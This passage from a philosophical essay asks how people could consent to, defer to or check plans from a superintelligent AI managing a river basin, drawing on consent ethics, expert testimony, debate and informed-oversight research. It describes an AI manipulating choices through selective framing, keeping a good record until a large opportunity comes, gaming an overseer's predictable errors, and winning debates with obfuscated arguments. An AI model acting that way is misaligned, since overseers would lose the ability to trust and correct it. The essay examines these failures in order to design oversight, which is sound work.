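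Requiring more understanding for valid consent wouldn't necessarily give her more control. When valid consent is impossible and doing nothing would do serious harm, Dougherty thinks the medic has to act in the refugee's best interests, much as a passer-by should restrain someone about to step onto a collapsing bridge. So arguing that the residents can't consent to what they don't understand risks putting the servant in the medic's position, with permission to do what it thinks best for them. But Dougherty also holds that a refusal can carry moral weight with less understanding than an acceptance needs, so the farmer could still say no. And his examples are emergencies, whereas the basin has time to look for a plan that its residents understand better.

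### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A doctor knows more than her patient, but she can usually list the main facts that might change the patient's mind. The servant may know a million such facts about a single farm. It can't tell the farmer all of them, and it may be able to predict which selection would lead her to sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a mild form of this problem in medicine. Disclosing every very serious risk can make a consent form so long that people understand less of it. A doctor who shortens the form doesn't know exactly how each cut will affect each patient's decision. If the servant does know, it can't choose what to include without influencing the outcome.

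The residents could reduce this influence by deciding what the servant must disclose before it has a plan to promote. The encyclopedia distinguishes a legal standard that requires disclosing whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent from one based on what the particular patient would find pertinent. In ordinary medicine, the tailored standard looks more respectful. But tailoring also gives a servant that can predict each person's reactions more opportunities to steer them, so a fixed list might be safer. It could cover each household's losses, the household's worst plausible outcome, and the best plan that spares its land. A fixed list will sometimes omit a fact that would have mattered to someone. The residents could let people ask about anything else, but people can only ask about things they have thought of.

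Sreenivasan's argument relies on an ethics committee that is independent of the researchers and understands the trial. The basin has no such committee, and its own hydrologists can't understand the plan either. Whether other experts or AI systems could do the committee's job is a separate question.

Some of the plan may also be impossible to describe to the farmer. Vincent can consent to a needle he has never heard of because "medical needle" is a fairly narrow category. If part of the plan works through the unnamed property of soils, prices and migration, the most specific category that the farmer and the servant share may be something like "a change to how the basin works", which is about as informative as a doctor asking to do something to a patient's body.

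Millum and Bromwich's account may avoid this problem. They hold that consent changes the rights and duties between people, so the farmer has to know which rights she is giving up, but not how the act works. The servant could tell her that this part of the plan will draw water from her well but won't touch her land or her freedom to leave. She would then know what she was permitting without understanding how the plan worked.

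This works less well when the harm is new to her. Dougherty imagines a researcher in 1900 who gives a patient a radium enema and has no duty to disclose the danger of radioactivity, because nobody has discovered it yet. A researcher who did the same in 2000 would know the danger and have to disclose it. The servant is like the researcher from 2000 with a patient from 1900. That researcher couldn't just say "radioactivity", but could say that the treatment may make the patient seriously ill in ten years, which would probably be enough. For some harms there may be no such plain description. Suppose the plan would slowly change how people in the basin relate to one another, in a way that they have no word for and might or might not mind. To say how bad this would be, the servant would have to decide how much they ought to mind it, which is part of what it was supposed to ask them.

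Even without a superintelligence, people face what philosophers call transformative experiences, which radically change what someone knows or values and so can be impossible to grasp beforehand. One response, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that consent to treatment remains valid if patients know they understand it poorly and prefer to go ahead anyway. That seems reasonable for a single operation, but a household that accepted a superintelligent servant's help on these terms for forty years, including every future project, would be agreeing to something much more open-ended.

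### Agreeing to limits instead of plans

The households might prefer to grant a general authorization. The servant could do whatever it judged best about floods, provided that it moved nobody without a new signature and kept every farm's water supply above an agreed level. Any household could withdraw. This is a little like agreeing to be surprised, except that the residents can write down in their own terms what they exclude.

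Such permission would still come from the residents, since they would choose the limits and could refuse the whole arrangement. Its scope would depend on what both sides took it to mean. In an example from Millum and Bromwich, Yusef agrees to let Shannon kiss him, which permits a kiss now but not one tomorrow, and doesn't permit her to cut his hair. Nobody has to spell this out because both know the conventions. There are no comparable conventions for how a superintelligence should interpret "whatever is best about floods". The residents would be safer if the servant needed fresh consent for any kind of act they had not discussed, though this would rule out many of the unfamiliar methods that made it useful.

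The right to withdraw comes from research ethics, where participants may leave a study at any point and can often return to ordinary care. The farmer can't return to a farm under a lake, and her withdrawal affects other people. If she may pull out in year eleven, she can stop a reservoir that people across the basin have planned around, but if she may not, she loses the right just before the event she most needed it for. Millum and Bromwich note that people can't retract some kinds of consent, such as consent to a transfer of property. The people of the basin could set a final date for withdrawal from each irreversible step and ask for new signatures before it. This gives each household a real choice at each stage, but by the later stages refusing will often mean living with a half-finished plan that other people made.

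### What people would agree to if they knew more

Instead of asking for signatures, the servant might work out what the farmer would agree to if she understood everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal of this kind for a superintelligence. The system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky offered this as an account of what an AI should aim at, so it doesn't have to be a theory of consent. It becomes one if someone claims that the residents have in effect approved the plan because better-informed versions of them would.

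Doctors who treat an unconscious patient in an emergency often appeal to what she would have agreed to, and Kant connected respect for people with treating them only in ways to which they *could* rationally consent. So it isn't absurd to think that hypothetical agreement has moral weight, but treating it as permission is harder to justify when the person is awake and able to answer.

Millum and Bromwich give an example that brings this out. A man asks to borrow a friend's car, and she says she'll think about it. He knows her well enough to predict, correctly, that she is going to agree, so he takes the car. She is outraged, and his accuracy is no defence. The decision was hers to make, and he made it for her. Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent has to be communicated. Other philosophers think it is a state of mind that nobody has to express, but even they require an actual state of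 mind. (Millum and Bromwich doubt that this rival view can draw a principled line between actual and hypothetical consent.)

The car's owner would at least have agreed with the knowledge and abilities she actually had. Extrapolation gives the farmer knowledge and mental speed that she lacks, then treats what that changed person would say as her answer. If she refuses to sign, the servant can reply that her better-informed self accepts. Her refusal counts only if the servant predicts that she would still refuse with that added knowledge and speed. Having authority over something includes being free to decide it badly. A doctor may not give a blood transfusion to a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses it, even if he is convinced that she would accept it after thinking about her faith for another ten years.

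The residents also can't check the extrapolation, so they would be no better placed than Conitzer's ants, whose preferences a council guessed. If they could follow the servant's reasoning about what they would want, they might not need the extrapolation, because they would presumably be close to wanting those things already.

Extrapolation still has legitimate uses. The servant could decline to propose any plan that it expects people would reject if they knew more, and ask for their consent to the rest. That would protect them from some of their own mistakes without overruling them. Extrapolation could also help the servant consider the interests of people who can't be asked, such as children born in year thirty, who will live beside the reservoir and had no chance to refuse it. An estimate of what they would accept may be the best anyone can offer them, though it isn't their consent.

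### Persuasion

All these accounts require consent to be voluntary, and those that require the least understanding depend on this the most. If the farmer needs to understand very little, her main protection is that nobody else is controlling her decision.

Conversations with AI systems can already shift people's political opinions, and a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive. It might be able to talk nearly every household in the valley into signing.

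But persuading someone isn't the same as controlling her. If a system gives the farmer true and relevant reasons and she acts on them, the decision is still hers, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that anyone's choice was involuntary. Bromwich and Millum treat control as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it invalidates consent. Even small cases are hard to settle. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who makes a prognosis seem more hopeful by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end, and it leaves open how far this undermines consent. The servant's account of the plan would involve thousands of such choices, and every sentence in it could still be true.

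An aligned servant presumably wouldn't try to trick the farmer. But it would believe that the plan was good, and the Brooklyn researchers also had benign reasons for what they left out. If the servant can predict how she will react to each wording, good intentions won't make its wording neutral. One partial safeguard would be for it to argue for refusing as skilfully as it argues for signing. If her answer depends on which case she hears first, it probably reflects the presentation more than her own judgement. A stable answer would be better evidence that the choice was hers, although both cases might share a framing that she would be more likely to notice if she understood more of the plan. So even if Millum and Bromwich are right that consent itself requires little understanding, the farmer may need much more to keep her decision voluntary when the servant is this persuasive.

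## The view that people can rely on experts, trustees and helpers

The farmer could ask why she should have to judge the plan at all. Patients choose surgeons without knowing how to operate, and they can refuse an operation. Ministers take advice from scientists whose papers they couldn't read, and they can ignore it. Shareholders own companies that their managers understand far better, and they can replace the board. In each case the people who know less have authority over the people who know more. On this view, the residents can govern their servant in much the same way.

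The expert and the person relying on him usually answer different parts of the question. The surgeon estimates how likely the patient is to walk again, and the patient decides whether that chance is worth six months in bed. Trusteeship requires even less understanding, since a trustee can manage property for someone who knows nothing about it, such as a small child. The trustee owes the child loyalty and must account for what he does, and a court can remove him. This can protect the child very well, but she isn't in charge of anything, so trusteeship alone would give the residents less than they want.

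### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is too strict to say people should believe only what they have evidence for, a standard that would make relying on experts irrational. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief, it is rational for her to hold that belief too, even if she hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, and wouldn't understand the evidence. Her own evidence shows that the expert has done the necessary work. Hardwig, a philosopher, uses himself as an example. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of effort would let him follow the evidence for relativity, but he still thinks he is right to believe it.

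Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build and improve, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. A group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analyzing a third of the results. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number, and none of them could have made the theoretical revisions the results might require. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things at second hand, or it is the group that knows them.

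Hardwig accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this: a layperson may have to give up an objection that still seems right to her, because only experts can tell whether it is any good. If a resident objected that the eastern dam had saved her grandparents' village, the servant would have a reply, and she would have to trust the servant's judgment of whether that reply was adequate.

Hardwig's argument depends on the chain of trust ending with someone who has the evidence. In physics, somebody understands each part of the experiment, and other physicists could learn to do that person's job. In the basin, the chain may end with the servant alone. Hardwig also allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they have reason to think an expert is lying or biased. He says this matters less among experts, because they will catch each other's lies and biases, but the servant has no peers in the basin who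 could catch it. Even if the residents can rationally believe the servant's predictions, they still have to decide whether fewer floods are worth losing a valley.

### Five ways to choose an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disputes Hardwig's description of trust in experts as blind. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much more useful than the rest for judging a superintelligence.

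A novice usually can't verify the premises of an expert's argument. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because coaching can produce them. The servant would presumably outperform any human opponent on both measures, whichever plan it was defending. That would confirm that it knew more than the basin's hydrologists, but not that it was right about this plan or was being honest. The residents might learn more from an argument between two AI systems, since each could point out what the other had left out.

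*Agreement* is useful only when experts are at least partly independent, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Suppose the residents think that an expert would endorse a good plan 90% of the time and a bad plan 30% of the time. One endorsement then triples the odds that the plan is good. If a second expert also endorses it, the odds rise further by a factor of

P(second endorses | first endorses, plan good) / P(second endorses | first endorses, plan bad).

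If the second expert is equally accurate and judges independently, this factor is also three, so the two endorsements together multiply the odds by nine. If he endorses whatever the first expert endorses, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and his endorsement adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if he goes along with the first expert only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for good and bad plans.

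Copies of one AI system are close to this case. Their outputs may vary at random, so asking several copies could catch some slips, but they are likely to share any deeper mistake. Suppose a second copy endorses every good plan and 90% of the bad plans that the first copy endorsed. Its agreement raises the odds that a plan is good by only about 11%. Systems from different developers might be more independent, though researchers have found that their errors overlap too.

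Human experts can also lose their independence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should keep judging the evidence for themselves, even if everyone else should often defer. If the basin's hydrologists endorsed whatever the servant proposed, the farmer would learn nothing from their endorsements that she couldn't learn from the servant.

*Credentials* depend on certifiers who have mastered the field, so they are another form of agreement between experts. From 1923, American courts similarly admitted scientific testimony only if its method was generally accepted in its field, and since 1993 the Supreme Court has recommended broader criteria that include peer review. If only the servant can follow a method, there are no other experts to accept or review it. Human engineers could still certify the servant's work on ordinary dams, but not the parts of the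 plan that depend on concepts they lack.

The residents can investigate *interests and biases* without knowing any hydrology. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The residents could ask who built the servant, who profits from the plan, and what the developers rewarded in training. But an AI system might have acquired a goal in training that nobody intended and no financial record would reveal. Goldman also warns that novices find a bias especially hard to detect when a whole field shares it. This problem would arise with copies of one system, because they would all have the same biases.

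*Track records* may be the best evidence a novice can get, according to Goldman, because everyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess today. Most people can't predict whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. The residents can check the servant's flood forecasts in the same way. Here it even helps if the advisers are copies, since one copy's record is good evidence about the others, whereas a surgeon's record is only weak evidence about her students.

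A track record is less useful for something that happens only once. The residents will flood the valley once, and they won't learn how well it turned out until it is too late to change their minds. They could extrapolate from the servant's smaller projects, but that assumes it will be as reliable and well-meaning when much more is at stake. A misaligned system that was waiting for a big enough opportunity would have an excellent record until it acted. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether laypeople can resolve disagreements even between human experts by assessing how reliable each side is.

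### When following is better than deciding

Even if the residents have good reason to believe the servant, it doesn't follow that they should do what it tells them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when one person has legitimate authority over another, and later revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority*. An authority passes if a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by deciding alone. Those reasons can include duties to other people as well as her own interests. If the authority passes, its directives replace her own weighing of those reasons. For example, a patient who halves her prescribed dose because it looks large may lose the benefit of having a doctor.

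The test applies separately to each person and each subject. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though most of her neighbours are. A superintelligence might leave no such exceptions, because it could know more than every resident about nearly everything, including which job would suit them or whom they should marry.

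Raz's second condition stops this from giving the servant authority over their whole lives. As *The Service Conception* restates it, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if they chose worse, but hardly anyone feels that way about setting a sluice gate. Much of the basin plan falls in between. Phasing out a crop, for example, is partly a technical question about water and partly a question about how families want to live. People also lose more by deciding for themselves as the servant improves. A village might accept one poor harvest in order to make its own choice, but it might not accept a hundred deaths.

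Raz also thinks that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, so the residents would still need Goldman's kinds of evidence. Oddly, a government could pass Raz's test without anyone having voted for it. Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies here too, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test is inadequate for political authorities. It could therefore be sensible for the residents to follow the servant without being in charge of it. They would be in charge only if they chose which matters to hand over and could take them back.

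### Help with a decision that remains one's own

People with intellectual disabilities often depend on helpers who understand their options much better than they do. *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making* describes supported decision-making, in which a trusted person, such as a relative or friend, helps someone make her own decisions. The helper works out what kind of support she needs, presents information in a form she can use, and agrees with her on how they will work together.

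The main alternative is substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides for her. According to *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, the committee that interprets the UN disability convention describes this as an arrangement in which the law can take away her power to decide, appoint a representative against her will, and let the representative follow what is objectively best for her instead of what she wants. The committee wants governments to replace such arrangements with support that respects her rights and preferences and doesn't depend on passing a test of mental capacity.

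The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that a choice can belong to someone who couldn't have reached it alone, which they call dependent agency. Liberal political theory usually assumes that people form their own idea of a good life and pursue it. Francis and Silvers argue that someone who can't form such an idea alone can still have one, and that a helper can assemble it from what she enjoys, seeks out and refuses over the years. They compare the helper's reasoning to a prosthetic leg, which does part of the work of walking, though the person is still the one who walks. Suppose a woman can't compare rents or read a lease, but she loves being near her sister and can't bear noise. A good helper could find her a quiet flat near her sister, and living there would be her choice.

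*Autonomy Benefits and Risks of Assistive Technologies* quotes Francis's argument that whether a choice counts as someone's own depends partly on how other people ought to treat it, and not only on how much of the thinking took place in her head. The paper agrees that using an aid doesn't make a choice any less one's own, but argues that it still matters ethically whether a person's values and plans come from her own thinking.

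People disagree about how much thinking this requires. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) contrasts the view that agency requires skills such as rational deliberation with the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's emphasis on the capacity to value things. If valuing is enough, the residents clearly qualify, however much more intelligent the servant is. *At the Edges of Liberal Care* offers some support for this from practice, arguing that carers in Britain manage to make people with intellectual disabilities free in the liberal sense, even though these people still depend heavily on others.

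This seems to be the best reason to doubt that directing a helper requires comparable intelligence. The person is less able than her helper and can't check most of the helper's reasoning, yet her life can follow her own idea of what is good. But it helps that helpers are human, because they know what loneliness is like and can recognize it in someone who can't describe it. They also mostly help with things the person has some experience of, such as homes, friends and food. If the basin plan has effects that nobody has experienced, the servant has no past reactions to interpret and would have to guess.

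Support can also turn into control. *Care and choice architecture* examines how relatives who support a person's decisions create the framework within which she chooses. Someone has to do this, since nobody can consider every flat in a city, but a brother who shows his sister only two flats has made much of the decision. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* adds that some support will inevitably be inadequate, so a supported decision isn't necessarily autonomous. It argues that for decisions with serious consequences, adequate support would have to develop, to some degree, the person's ability to reflect on herself.

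The UN committee requires that support be voluntary, proportionate to the person's needs, and subject to safeguards against abuse. These safeguards depend heavily on other people. If the brother steers his sister towards a flat that suits him, another relative or a social worker can visit and notice, because they understand flats as well as he does. The residents could also make the servant's help voluntary and limit it to what they asked for, but they would find it much harder to find anyone who could notice that it had steered them.

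### AI advisers

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI could help people stay informed and in charge. Trustworthy AI advisers could tell people their options, predict the consequences and explain how confident they are in each prediction. One of Shulman's examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, in which better advice could have helped governments see the consequences of their choices earlier. Journalists and voters could consult such advisers too, so politicians would find it harder to defend predictably bad decisions.

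In the basin, every household could have its own adviser. The farmer's adviser would read all four million pages and look for anything that might hurt her. She could ask it which version of the plan would spare her land and what everyone else would lose under that version. It could warn her when the servant's summary was true but misleading. She still wouldn't understand the hydrology, but she would be in about the same position as a minister with an excellent scientific staff.

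This account of what trustworthy advisers could do is persuasive, but the residents still have to find out which advisers are trustworthy. An adviser that can understand the whole plan is probably a superintelligence as well. If it is a copy of the servant, its agreement gives them very little assurance. They have more reason to trust a weaker system that people have tested thoroughly, but it may miss the same things they would. Shulman doesn't take good behaviour for granted either, and in the same interview he discusses how hard it could be to prevent coups once armies and police forces depend on AI.

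### What human trust rests on

People trust surgeons partly for their knowledge and partly because others can catch their mistakes. A patient can ask for a second opinion or sue, and a judge who knows no medicine can hear from a surgeon on each side. Other doctors will notice if too many of a surgeon's patients die. Similarly, ministers hear from scientists who disagree with each other, and auditors inspect what managers report. In each case, someone with roughly the expert's own ability, and often with a reason to find fault, is looking for mistakes.

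This is the main objection to relying on the servant as people rely on experts. The basin could keep all its courts, auditors and rival hydrologists, but none of them could follow the plan well enough to find what was wrong with it. Rost's claim that checks on power weaken together once nobody can judge performance without help also applies here. In most examples that make reliance on experts look safe, somebody else is close to the expert in ability, even when the patient is far behind.

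The objection is weaker when the residents can see the results and try again. If the servant manages irrigation badly one summer, farmers will know by the autumn and can give the job to someone else. The residents could make the larger plan easier to judge and correct by insisting on a trial in one small tributary, or by choosing a slower version that leaves the old levees standing until the new wetlands work. They would give up some of the benefits, and a trial might not reveal harms that appear only when the whole basin changes.

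Other AI systems might be able to take the rival surgeon's place. They would need to be roughly as capable as the servant, make different mistakes and have some reason to expose its errors. The residents would still have to work out which of the two experts was right, without being able to follow either one's reasoning.

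## The view that checking a result takes less ability than producing it

People who can't follow an expert's reasoning can sometimes test the result. A Sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike bases AI oversight on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. People miss many of the bugs in a large program, but if an AI system points to a suspicious line, they can judge much more easily whether it is a bug. If the principle extends to superintelligence, people could reject bad plans without being able to write, or even follow, a good one.

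### Testing a claim about colour without seeing colour

Computer scientists study this idea through interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a stronger prover before accepting or rejecting its claim. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and his friend claims they differ in colour. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

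If the balls differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she has to guess and will be right half the time, so a false claim survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. An interactive proof requires that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted (completeness) and that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of getting a false one accepted (soundness).

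The man gets very good evidence that the balls differ in colour, though he can't see the difference himself. He doesn't have to trust his friend, because he knows whether he swapped the balls and she can find out only by seeing the difference she claims to see.

But the test works only if the man can swap the balls and remember what he did, and if his friend can't see the swap in a mirror. The balls must also be alike in everything but colour. If one has a scratch, she could pass even if both were red. So the test shows only that she can tell the balls apart, and he needs some other reason to think she does it by colour.

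A similar method works in arithmetic. Suppose the servant claims that a table of numbers *C* is the product of two other tables, *A* and *B*, each with a thousand rows and columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications, while one run of a test due to Rusins Freivalds takes at most three million. The verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions again reduce the risk of missing an error to about one in a million.

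### Debate

Few parts of a river plan can be tested so neatly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a more general method, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Both systems are given the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

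"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of beaches, prices and temperatures. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can judge an opening move by watching two strong players finish the game and counting the score.

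Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized judge, a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only fairly easy problems. If one powerful system may propose a solution, the judge can also settle problems such as large Sudokus, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system may object, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there a plan that survives every objection?", and each further exchange lets it settle harder ones. If the number of exchanges can grow with the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which consists of the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

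A judge could settle a dispute over a long forecast for the basin by checking a small part of it. Suppose the servant runs a day-by-day model of the river for forty years, which is 14,610 days. It reports the state of the river on the last day and at the halfway point. A rival system says which half contains a mistake, the servant reports the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 14 halvings they disagree about a single day, and the judge only has to check that day's calculation. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for models without any element of chance, so the residents would have to fix the sequence of weather beforehand. They would also learn only that the servant had run the model correctly, not that the model describes the basin accurately.

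The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. A false answer can win if the opposing debater misses the decisive objection. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warn that debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Experiments with real judges have shown some promise, but debate has a theoretical weakness that even very capable debaters might not overcome.

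### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with an example from Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. Nine times out of ten he will challenge a true one and lose the debate, although he was right that the number isn't prime.

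Such arguments arose naturally in early experiments with debate. A plan with forty thousand steps that all look fine could easily be one. A rival system might have good grounds for thinking the plan will fail but be unable to identify a bad step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's job in response. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for these smaller claims, including how their errors might be related. Alice must then choose one claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round examines that claim in the same way. In the last round, a human judge answers a small question directly. Alice gains only when she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities.

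Bob can now say that each of the ten ranges is 90% likely to be free of factors, and that exactly one of them isn't. Those estimates are consistent, and Alice can't improve on any of them, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Her argument can therefore fail without anyone finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good enough to stop a dishonest Alice from winning on average, using computing power not too much greater than hers. But the computing power he needs rises exponentially with the number of claims per round, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few claims at a time.

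An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to the smaller claims her argument uses and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and Alice claims that most do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. A chain of a thousand steps that all have to be right is much more fragile. Its chance of error can be a thousand times that of each step, so ρ is 1,000.

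This method rejects true arguments that are too fragile, because it can't distinguish them from false arguments of the same kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That seems right for the basin, where the residents can refuse a plan and keep things as they are. But the servant would have to find plans supported by several lines of evidence, and those plans may be worse than the best one it knows.

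An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the mistake and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### Knowing what the servant knows

A professor who is far cleverer than her student, and could write a better essay, may still not notice that he copied his from an obscure book, because only he knows which book he used. Paul Christiano raised this as the informed oversight problem in 2016, using the example of an AI that may plagiarize when asked for original art.

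Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An overseer *B* rewards an agent *A* for an action *y*. The reward, *B*(*y*), is the overseer's estimate of the action's true value, *U*(*y*). Maximizing the reward amounts to maximizing the true value only if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict the estimate's errors. Otherwise the agent can earn a high reward by choosing actions that the overseer overrates. This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent.

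So an overseer of comparable or greater intelligence could still fail for lack of the right information. An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking as well as its actions. But *informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. That would be difficult for residents whose servant uses concepts they lack.

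In 2021 Christiano and colleagues described the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose the residents use river gauges to detect floods. Silt has blocked two of the gauges, and the servant's internal model of the river reflects this. The residents want it to report the river's actual condition, whatever the gauges show. They could train it on questions whose answers they already know, but it might learn either to report what it knows or to report what a resident would conclude from the gauges. Both habits give the same answers in every case the residents can check, so they would do equally well in training, but they give different answers when the gauges mislead the residents.

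No general solution is known. A fully aligned servant would presumably mention the silt, but the residents can't confirm that it would by checking its answers to questions they already understand.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The classical theory of interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm that makes no mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace it with a person who can make them. She chooses a check, the AI supplies the details she needs, and she carries out the check. She rejects the claim if any check fails, and each pass adds evidence until she reaches a threshold she set beforehand.

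For false claims, the guarantee depends on two error rates. One is the probability *q* that a false claim passes a check that she performs correctly. The other is the probability that she performs a check incorrectly, which is at most 1 − *c* if she gets at least a proportion *c* of them right. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose that one time in ten the colour-blind man misremembers whether he swapped the balls. Then *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, so the bound is 0.55 per round. Over 20 rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most about one in 156,000. But a true claim fails whenever he misremembers, so it survives all 20 rounds only about 12% of the time. With more rounds, he rejects more false claims but also more true ones. If he stops after six, a false claim has a less than 3% chance of surviving, and a true one about 53%.

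Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. With *c* at 0.9, an organizer who wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule needs more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would be better, and would take only 200. Random checks work well when a false claim fails many of them, as it does with the balls, but they can easily miss a single bad step in a long plan. Computer scientists can rewrite a proof so that any error shows up in many places, but only if the proof is already in formal language.

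Breaking up a review can still help, because people do small checks more reliably. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies two matrices directly has about a 6% risk of error, while five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to about 3%. But they assumed these figures, and their simulations used AI systems as verifiers, so neither shows how well people would do.

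The limit on human error also has to hold however the AI behaves, even if it gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. This is hard to guarantee with a superintelligent servant, which could know which comparisons a tired resident tends to get wrong. The residents therefore can't establish the limit just by measuring how often people make mistakes on average.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

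Mathematicians can avoid most of this human error by writing proofs in a programming language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify each step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not yet made public. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

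About 42% of the main results had Lean versions of their proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs without Lean versions. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

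If that paper had a Lean proof, her colleague could know that the result was true without understanding why. He would have to trust Lean's checking program and read the formal statement of the theorem, along with the definitions it uses. The statement and definitions can be very short even when the proof is a thousand pages long. This is probably the best current example of people checking work they couldn't have produced.

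But he would still have to judge carefully whether the formal statement matches what was meant, because the computer will certify a proof even if it proves the wrong statement. In Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, any number divided by zero is zero, so a statement about averages might be true for a reason its reader never considered.

The written explanation can also differ from what the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean code isn't a faithful translation of the written paper. The written paper claims more than the code proves in at least one place, so the Lean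 version doesn't guarantee the paper is correct.

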